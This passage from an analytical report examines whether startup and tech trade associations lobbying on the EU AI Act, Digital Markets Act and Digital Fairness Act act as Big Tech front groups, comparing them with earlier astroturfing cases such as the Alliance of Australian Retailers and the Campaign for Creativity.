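CCIA mentioned small firms in its October 2025 submission, but not in the part on the AI Act. It argued that cookie rules hurt personalised advertising and therefore the "SMEs and smaller companies" that its members serve. According to unspecified "internal data", cookie banners left smaller operators with a conversion rate 46 per cent lower than larger platforms had. CCIA did not explain how the figures were collected or compared.

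This is the kind of argument the Observatory complains about, since CCIA's members also sell the advertising. But CCIA was open about the connection, describing the small firms as its members' customers and partners. In its January 2026 paper on the AI proposals, CCIA mentioned SMEs mainly to object to separate rules for them.

The Observatory and LobbyControl quote two passages from DOT Europe, and neither mentions startups or SMEs. These are too few to establish how DOT Europe argued in the rest of its submission and letter. The evidence therefore does not show that either association presented its demands on the AI Act changes as the needs of startups.

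### Access to the Commission

The Observatory also counted 138 attendees at the Commission's preparatory workshops on the omnibus, of which 114 (83 per cent) were companies and 9 were civil society organisations. Companies have to apply the rules, so many will naturally attend a workshop on practical problems. People affected by AI decisions also have practical experience of the rules, but they had very little representation. The totals do not separate Big Tech from smaller companies.

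The Observatory also found that at least a third of the supporters of "EU needs AI", an open letter promoted by Meta, have links to the company. A reader who took the list for a spontaneous gathering of European businesses would have been misled about those supporters. But a link can be anything from funding to a commercial partnership, and it does not show that Meta told a supporter to sign. The count is also not evidence of the other supporters' motives.

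### Other explanations for matching demands

Lobby papers can match a law because the lobbyists persuaded the Commission, because several groups wanted the same thing for their own reasons, or because everybody was responding to the same problem. The late standards were one such problem, and startups, large companies and governments could all see the delay.

The European Commission also sought views widely at about the same time. It lists a public consultation, a call for evidence, a "reality check" with stakeholders and a panel of SMEs. It could have heard the same complaint about deadlines from a small firm and from Google.

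In October 2025 the European AI Forum (2025), a network of AI associations, asked for the removal of Article 49(2). In *Digital Omnibus strengthens European AI companies*, published after the proposal, the Forum said that the Commission had included many of its demands, among them the delay and easier registration. KI Bundesverband made a similar claim for itself. Such matches are easy to find, and someone who compared only these associations' papers with the proposal could conclude that the associations had written it.

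France Digitale, the French startup association, also thought the AI proposals would generally benefit startups. None of these associations is a perfect comparison, because their members or sponsors may also include large technology companies.

KI Bundesverband made a demand against larger companies when it asked lawmakers to stop large deployers from using contracts to shift compliance duties onto small providers that do not control how customers use their systems. This would matter to the 20-person firm if a large employer insisted that the firm accept all responsibility for its recruitment tool. The published summary of Allied for Startups' March position does not mention this problem.

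Individual founders also wanted a pause. On 30 June 2025, dozens of European startups and investors published an open letter calling the AI Act a "rushed ticking time bomb", according to Sifted's *Startups rally against AI Act ahead of crunch EU meeting* (2025). The signatories included both founders of the Dutch navigation company TomTom. TomTom's public affairs director complained about missing standards and unclear rules for companies that use other firms' models.

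Sifted does not report who funds the signatories, so they may have financial ties to Big Tech. The reasons founders gave are more informative. Oscar Höglund, co-founder of the music company Epidemic Sound, wanted a pause partly because he feared that the code of practice would weaken copyright duties. CCIA had opposed a public summary of copyrighted training material in 2023. Meta also wanted a pause, but Höglund hoped for stronger copyright protection afterwards.

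The January analysis is therefore decent evidence that the Commission gave Big Tech much of what it wanted, but weaker evidence that it did so because of Big Tech's lobbying. It is no evidence that sponsors control Allied for Startups. Control is hardly an issue for CCIA and DOT Europe, because their stated job is to represent their members.

### The Digital Markets Act as a test

A better test of Allied for Startups' independence is an issue on which startups and platforms want different things. The Digital Markets Act restrains "gatekeepers", the very large platforms that other businesses rely on to reach customers. In its April 2026 review, the European Commission says the Act is meant to ensure fair and open digital markets, including for SMEs that use these platforms.

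Some startup organisations strongly support the Digital Markets Act. The American startup accelerator Y Combinator urged the White House to back it in March 2025, as EMEA Tribune's *Y Combinator urges the White House to support Europe’s Digital Markets Act* reports. By contrast, Apple (2025) told the Commission that the EU should repeal the Act.

Allied for Startups took neither position. In Allied for Startups' *Position on the first review of the Digital Markets Act*, dated 30 September 2025, it gave four main messages:

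- Thresholds should not create "glass ceilings" for growing companies, and large companies should remain able to buy startups.
- The EU should avoid one-size-fits-all rules and overlaps with other laws.
- National authorities should not enforce the rules in different ways.
- Startups should keep access to affordable, data-driven advertising.

All four arguments concern the Act's possible costs, and a gatekeeper could accept every one of them. The "glass ceiling" argument is particularly weak because very few startups need to plan for becoming gatekeepers. A company normally becomes one only if it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and either €7.5 billion or more in annual EU turnover or a market value of at least €75 billion.

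The concern about acquisitions is more serious. Many founders and investors hope to sell to a larger company, and fewer possible buyers could mean lower sale prices and less early investment. But a startup that competes with Google has a different interest from one that hopes Google will buy it, and Allied for Startups wrote mainly about the latter.

CCIA also used the phrases "glass ceiling" and "one-size-fits-all" in its October submission. Both are common in Brussels, and the two associations asked for different things on enforcement. CCIA wanted more time for the procedures in which the Commission spells out what a gatekeeper must do, and a right to an oral hearing for gatekeepers. Allied for Startups asked for fast enforcement because startups need "timely remedies to compete effectively".

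That request is evidence that Allied for Startups does not simply repeat its sponsors' demands. But it is the last of six recommendations, and the group named no specific duty that it wanted the Commission to enforce more strictly, such as one on app store terms, which an app developer might have expected. The position is friendlier to gatekeepers than Y Combinator's but much less friendly than Apple's.

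Agreement with Big Tech could reflect sponsors' influence, but it could equally reflect the interests of member associations whose startups hope to be bought or depend on cheap advertising. The published position alone can't separate these explanations, but drafts, members' comments and correspondence with sponsors would help.

### The Digital Fairness Act and the groups' replies

The three groups did coordinate openly on another law, the EU's planned Digital Fairness Act, which targets manipulative design and other unfair practices online. In June 2025 they all signed EuroISPA's *Joint industry statement on the Digital Fairness Act* (2025). Other signatories included Eurochambres, which represents chambers of commerce, and IAB Europe, which represents the online advertising industry. The statement does not show who led the coordination.

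CCIA and DOT Europe signed an April 2026 joint statement on the AI omnibus, which the Business Software Alliance published. Allied for Startups does not appear in its alphabetical place among the signatories.

Allied for Startups replied to the Observatory in February 2026 about the Digital Fairness Act, not AI. It said it supported consumer protection and wanted new rules to fit existing ones. It defended targeted advertising that complied with data protection law as a way for young companies to find customers and compete with established ones. CCIA and DOT Europe gave no substantive reply.

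The advertising argument is plausible, because a new company with no reputation gains a lot from reaching the few people likely to buy its product. The argument also suits Google and Meta, which sell those adverts. Startups and platforms both want targeted advertising to stay legal, but startups want to pay less for it and platforms want to charge more. In its reply, Allied for Startups defends the advertising without discussing what the platforms charge.

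## How do these groups compare with earlier front groups?

Allied for Startups resembles earlier front groups in that large companies help pay for a body that speaks in the name of small ones. Unlike most of them, it has established startup associations as members. DOT Europe and CCIA resemble front groups much less, because they say openly whom they represent.

### What counts as astroturfing

Astroturfing means making a sponsor's campaign look like the spontaneous demand of citizens or small businesses. The word comes from AstroTurf, a brand of artificial grass. According to *Astroturf Lobbying in the EU* (Lits, 2019), the American senator Lloyd Bentsen coined it in 1986, after the liquor industry sent his office an unusual number of letters that appeared to come from citizens worried about new rules for the liquor business.

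Lits adopts the definition of astroturfing that the researcher Boulay proposed in 2012, under which a campaign must both hide its true source and pretend to come from citizens. A company that lobbies under its own name does neither.

*Astroturf* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2004) uses a simple mathematical model to explain why hiding the source of lobbying works. An official has to decide how strict a rule should be without knowing how much harm it would prevent. The affected company always wants a lenient rule, so the official learns nothing from its lobbying. The official learns more from an interest group that dislikes strict rules but also cares about the harm. Lobbying costs the group money, so it campaigns only when the harm is low and a strict rule would be a serious mistake. If the group stays silent, the official can infer that the harm is high.

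A secret subsidy makes that inference unreliable. Suppose the harm is equally likely to be 2 or 8 on a ten-point scale, and the official wants the rule to match it. If the group pays for its own campaign, it campaigns only when the harm is 2, so the official gets the rule right every time. If the company secretly subsidises the group when the harm is 8, the group campaigns in both cases. The official can then do no better than choose 5, which is three points too strict when the harm is 2 and three points too lenient when it is 8. The subsidy doesn't have to cover the full cost of the campaign, because the group already wants a lenient rule.

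Officials may likewise take a startup association's opposition as a sign that a rule would hurt startups, but a sponsor's money makes that sign less reliable.

Lyon and Maxwell distinguish astroturfing from the "bear hug," in which a company openly pays a group to change its lobbying. They conclude that forcing companies to disclose astroturf spending would help officials but not solve the problem, because companies could turn to other methods. A group that names its sponsors is not astroturfing in the strict sense, but the money may still affect what it says.

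These accounts suggest four tests for a group that claims to speak for small firms:

- **Members:** do real members govern it?
- **Funding:** does it disclose who pays?
- **Drafting:** who writes its positions?
- **Interests:** do its members want something different from the funder?

Astroturfing can occur without a conflict of interests. In Lyon and Maxwell's model, the company pays a group that already shares its views. But a conflict makes the practice worse, because the group then argues against the interests of the people it claims to represent.

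Lits also looked for signs of astroturfing in the language of position papers on shale gas from 21 trade associations, 12 non-governmental organisations and one astroturf group, the Responsible Energy Citizens Coalition. The coalition's arguments differed significantly from those of the genuine non-governmental organisations. In a later paper, Lits (2020) found that the coalition's communication matched that of the organisations behind its creation. Lits knew from the start that the coalition was an astroturf group, but matching arguments are much weaker evidence when nobody has established who created or runs a group.

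### The Alliance of Australian Retailers

In 2010 the Australian government planned to remove branding from cigarette packs, leaving large health warnings and the product's name in standard type. Less than three weeks before the federal election that August, a new group called the Alliance of Australian Retailers began advertising against the plan. Its spokeswoman said it represented around 15,000 mostly small businesses, International Business Times reported.

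Three tobacco companies paid for the campaign. British American Tobacco contributed A$2.2 million, Philip Morris A$2.16 million and Imperial Tobacco A$1.08 million, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Alliance of Australian Retailers*. *Tobacco industry arguments, strategies and tactics*, a history of the dispute written by supporters of plain packaging, reports that the companies had promised another A$3.74 million for the next phase.

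These two sources disagree about whether the Alliance disclosed its tobacco industry connections at launch. Tobacco Tactics says it did not, while the history says it was open about tobacco support from the start. The history is more convincing. Philip Morris confirmed its backing just before the first advertisements ran, according to International Business Times' *Philip Morris backs ad blitz against Labor’s tobacco packaging plan*. Tobacco Tactics itself cites a copy of the Alliance's website from 7 August 2010, within days of the launch, as naming the three companies.

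The extent of the companies' control was secret until 10 September 2010, when the Australian broadcaster ABC reported on leaked emails, contracts and other internal documents. *10A.5 Mechanisms of influence* (Freeman, Barnsley and Winstanley, 2019) explains that Philip Morris had approached a public relations firm, the Civic Group, in May, before the Alliance existed, because it wanted a campaign during the election to stop plain packaging.

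According to the University of Bath's *Big Tobacco create retail group as a disguise*, Chris Argent, Philip Morris's director of corporate affairs, helped run the Alliance day to day. He and the Civic Group discussed how the Alliance should answer journalists and agreed that it should not give exact amounts if asked about funding. In one email, Argent asked which messages Philip Morris would deliver "in its own voice" and which it would leave to third parties.

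The Alliance barely existed as an organisation. A month after its launch, it had no bank account, and nobody had paid the $83 needed to register its business name. When the spokeswoman accepted interviews, someone complained by email that she had agreed "without telling us".

Some of the Alliance's retail support was real but short-lived. The supermarket chain Coles, which chaired the board of the convenience stores' association, said it had been misled and made the association withdraw within days. Woolworths, another large chain, left the association over the campaign. By early 2011, the Alliance's website listed three member bodies, representing service stations, newsagents and independent retailers.

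The campaign failed to stop the law, and plain packaging took full effect in December 2012. British American Tobacco denied in 2013 that it had acted covertly, saying its campaigning was "done openly and transparently". *‘It will harm business and increase illicit trade’*, a study of the evidence that tobacco companies submitted to a British consultation on packaging, includes two reports that Deloitte had prepared for the Alliance. The Alliance applied for deregistration in 2019.

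The Alliance does fairly well on the funding test, since it named its backers, and reasonably well on the interests test, because shops that sell cigarettes lose money when people stop smoking. It clearly fails the drafting test. Anyone could have known in August 2010 who was paying, but not that Philip Morris was helping to decide what the retailers would say, so publishing the names of sponsors is a weaker defence than it first appears.

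A group can have real members and still act as a front. The International Tobacco Growers' Association, founded in 1984, says it presents the cause of millions of farmers. Freeman and colleagues report that it claimed to be independent of manufacturers, but that internal documents show tobacco companies used it as a lobbying front. Farmers and cigarette companies both want people to keep smoking, but farmers want a high price for their leaf and the companies want a low one. The association is a closer parallel to Allied for Startups than the hastily assembled Alliance is.

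### The Campaign for Creativity

The software patent case is closer in setting to the AI Act, because it involved an EU law, large technology companies and competing claims about small firms. In 2005 the European Parliament was considering a directive on patents for "computer-implemented inventions". Many large software companies wanted strong patent protection. Opponents feared that small developers could not afford patents or court cases.

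The Campaign for Creativity lobbied MEPs for software patents. LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory's *Watchdogs criticise "misleading" software patents campaign* (2005) says that the campaign pretended to represent artists, musicians, designers, engineers and software developers. Simon Gentry, a lobbyist who owned the London firm Campbell Gentry, ran the campaign. Its English website named Microsoft, the German software company SAP and the trade association CompTIA as supporters, but the French and German versions did not.

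Nobody has established who paid for most of the campaign. Gentry told LobbyControl that companies contributed to particular activities, sometimes with rooms or legal help, but he would not explain the finances. He said the campaign had about a hundred individual supporters, who gave no money. In *EU patents bill raises concerns over lobbying* (Jones, 2005), he said he "overwhelmingly" funded it from his own business and that it was "nonsense" to call it a front for large companies. His two accounts of the funding could both be true if the companies' contributions were small.

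The campaign also argued that software patents mattered to small businesses, citing a study that found small and medium-sized companies held one in five patents. The Register (2005) pointed out that large firms therefore held four in five. The study was by the Business Software Alliance, now BSA, which organised the 2022 letter on general-purpose AI.

Small software firms mostly appeared on the side opposing the directive. *A Comparison between Political Claims Analysis and Discourse Network Analysis* (Leifeld and Haunss, 2010) examined 124 newspaper articles from Germany, Britain, France and Poland. Supporters of the directive argued that patents would bring small firms venture capital, while opponents argued that these firms lacked the knowledge and money to use the patent system. But whenever the newspapers reported small firms' own arguments, those arguments were against software patents.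 Newspapers may have missed small firms that wanted patents. Still, the coverage shows that large companies' claims about small firms were not a reliable guide to those firms' views.

In July 2005 the Parliament rejected the directive by 648 votes to 14. Leifeld and Haunss's *Political discourse networks and the conflict over software patents in Europe* calls this an unusual victory for a coalition mainly of individuals and small and medium-sized companies. The campaign then won the Observatory's first prize for bad lobbying, with 7,035 of 8,325 votes in an online poll, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *‘Worst EU Lobbying’ Award 2005* (2005). The poll measures the campaign's notoriety among people who voted on a critic's website and is not evidence about its funding.

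Gentry replaced the campaign with the Innovation and Creativity Group, which promised to publish all its contributions. Corporate Europe Observatory's *How the Campaign for Creativity morphed into the Innovation and Creativity Group* (2006) found no figures on the group's website. Gentry said there were none to report. He had earlier asked the campaign's supporters how open the new group should be, and said they wanted companies to be able to donate privately. The last two stages of that consultation were confidential.

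Outsiders can't check much about a consultation of that kind. The same is true of Allied for Startups' statement that it consults its member associations when forming its positions, although those associations are established organisations that could object publicly.

### The Digital Services Act and the 2022 complaints

Allied for Startups was itself accused of being a front group over the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on the duties of online platforms. During the negotiations, some MEPs wanted to restrict targeted advertising, which uses data about people to choose the adverts they see. Allied for Startups, SME Connect and the Connected Commerce Council, which all presented themselves as voices of smaller businesses, argued that such limits would hurt small firms.

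Allied for Startups later repeated this argument over the Digital Fairness Act. In Lyon and Maxwell's terms, the important question is whether the groups would have campaigned as hard without money from companies that sell advertising.

In October 2022 three MEPs filed complaints about the lobbying, naming the three groups as well as Google, Meta, Amazon, CCIA and the online advertising association IAB Europe. Being named does not make CCIA a front group, since the complaints also named companies that lobby under their own names. Allied for Startups told Schyns in its defence that its sponsors have no voting rights. By February 2023 the Observatory had found no public follow-up to the complaints. The later correction to Allied for Startups' declared budget followed a separate complaint.

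There is some evidence that Google planned to work through others. A leaked lobbying document from 2020 highlighted the use of third parties to echo the company's message, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Lobby watchdogs file complaint against Apple front group*. This does not show that Allied for Startups was one of those third parties, or that anyone dictated the group's position on advertising.

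### ACT | The App Association

The Observatory and LobbyControl made a stronger accusation against ACT | The App Association, which says it represents app developers. In July 2023 they complained to the Transparency Register that Apple provided more than half of ACT's funding and that ACT was not transparent about its membership. They wanted the register to ban it.

The conflict of interests is easier to see with app stores than with targeted advertising. Apple sets the terms on which developers can sell apps to iPhone users, and the Digital Markets Act limits its power to do so. LobbyControl found that ACT's positions on that law were close to Apple's. According to the complaint, ACT had also repeatedly intervened on Apple's side in competition cases. Some developers may prefer a single trusted app store, so the positions alone do not prove that Apple controlled ACT. But ACT depends on Apple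 for half its income, which gives it an obvious reason to avoid opposing the company.

ACT also lobbied for software patents in Europe under its earlier name, the Association for Competitive Technology, and its president sat on the board of Gentry's second group. In 2006 Corporate Europe Observatory described ACT as close to Microsoft and said it regularly claimed to lobby for small and medium-sized firms. If Corporate Europe Observatory's accounts of ACT then and now are both right, ACT's positions have suited two different large companies at different times. That would be better evidence of a sponsor's influence than one matching position, although both accounts come from the same critic.

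LobbyControl also asked for a rule requiring commercial associations to name their funders in the register. The rule would also show how much of Allied for Startups' income comes from Big Tech.

### How today's groups do on the four tests

*Is Big Tech lobbying you?*, a LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory briefing for MEPs and their assistants, names four "astroturfing associations": SME Connect, Allied for Startups, ACT and the European Cloud Alliance. It lists the funder of Allied for Startups as US Big Tech in general. DOT Europe and CCIA are not on the list, although LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory criticise both elsewhere.

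That distinction is right, but "front group" is too strong a label for Allied for Startups. According to the briefing, such groups "pretend to represent small and medium enterprises". Allied for Startups is backed by real startup associations and has acknowledged its sponsors, whereas Boulay's definition requires a hidden source. The label could still be accurate if the sponsors have more influence than the group admits.

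| Group | Members | Funding | Drafting | Interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alliance of Australian Retailers | A few retail bodies, but Philip Morris helped to run it | Named backers, hid amounts | Philip Morris and a public relations firm planned the messages | Mostly shared: both profit from cigarettes |
| Campaign for Creativity | About 100 supporters; a lobbyist ran it | Named some backers, gave no amounts | Gentry ran the campaign | Conflict with many small software firms |
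| ACT | Unclear, according to the complaint | More than half from Apple, according to the complaint | Unknown | Likely conflict over app store terms |
| Allied for Startups | National startup associations; it says sponsors have no vote | Acknowledged sponsors; amounts unknown | In consultation with members, by its own account | Conflict on some issues, such as duties for AI model builders |
| DOT Europe | Technology companies, with Big Tech on the board | Published member list | Members agree by consensus, by its own account | Funders are members, though smaller ones may disagree |
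| CCIA | Technology companies, including four of Big Tech | Openly funded by industry | Speaks for its member companies | Funders are members, though smaller ones may disagree |

Allied for Startups does worst on funding amounts and drafting. A more recent Australian case also involves undisclosed funding amounts. The convenience stores' association that left the Alliance in 2010 refused in 2023 to tell a Senate inquiry how much tobacco and vaping money it had received, according to *New image, same tactics*. The association is a real trade body with real members, but without that figure outsiders cannot judge how much it depends on the industry.

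The comparison with tobacco is limited by the available evidence. Some 14 million internal tobacco documents became public through whistleblowers and American court cases, and the 2010 leak added the emails about the Alliance. Researchers can therefore show who created a group, who paid for it and who planned its messages. For Allied for Startups, they have sponsors' names, published positions and critics' accounts, but no comparable correspondence with Google or Meta.

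Allied for Startups' history also makes a hidden corporate origin less likely. The Alliance appeared weeks before an election and had no bank account. Allied for Startups has worked on many laws for more than a decade and has sometimes supported measures a large platform might dislike, such as fast enforcement of the Digital Markets Act. Sponsors could still have gained influence over the years, as the tobacco companies did over the growers' association. In February 2023 the Observatory and LobbyControl opened Lobbyleaks, an encrypted mailbox where insiders can send evidence of such influence.
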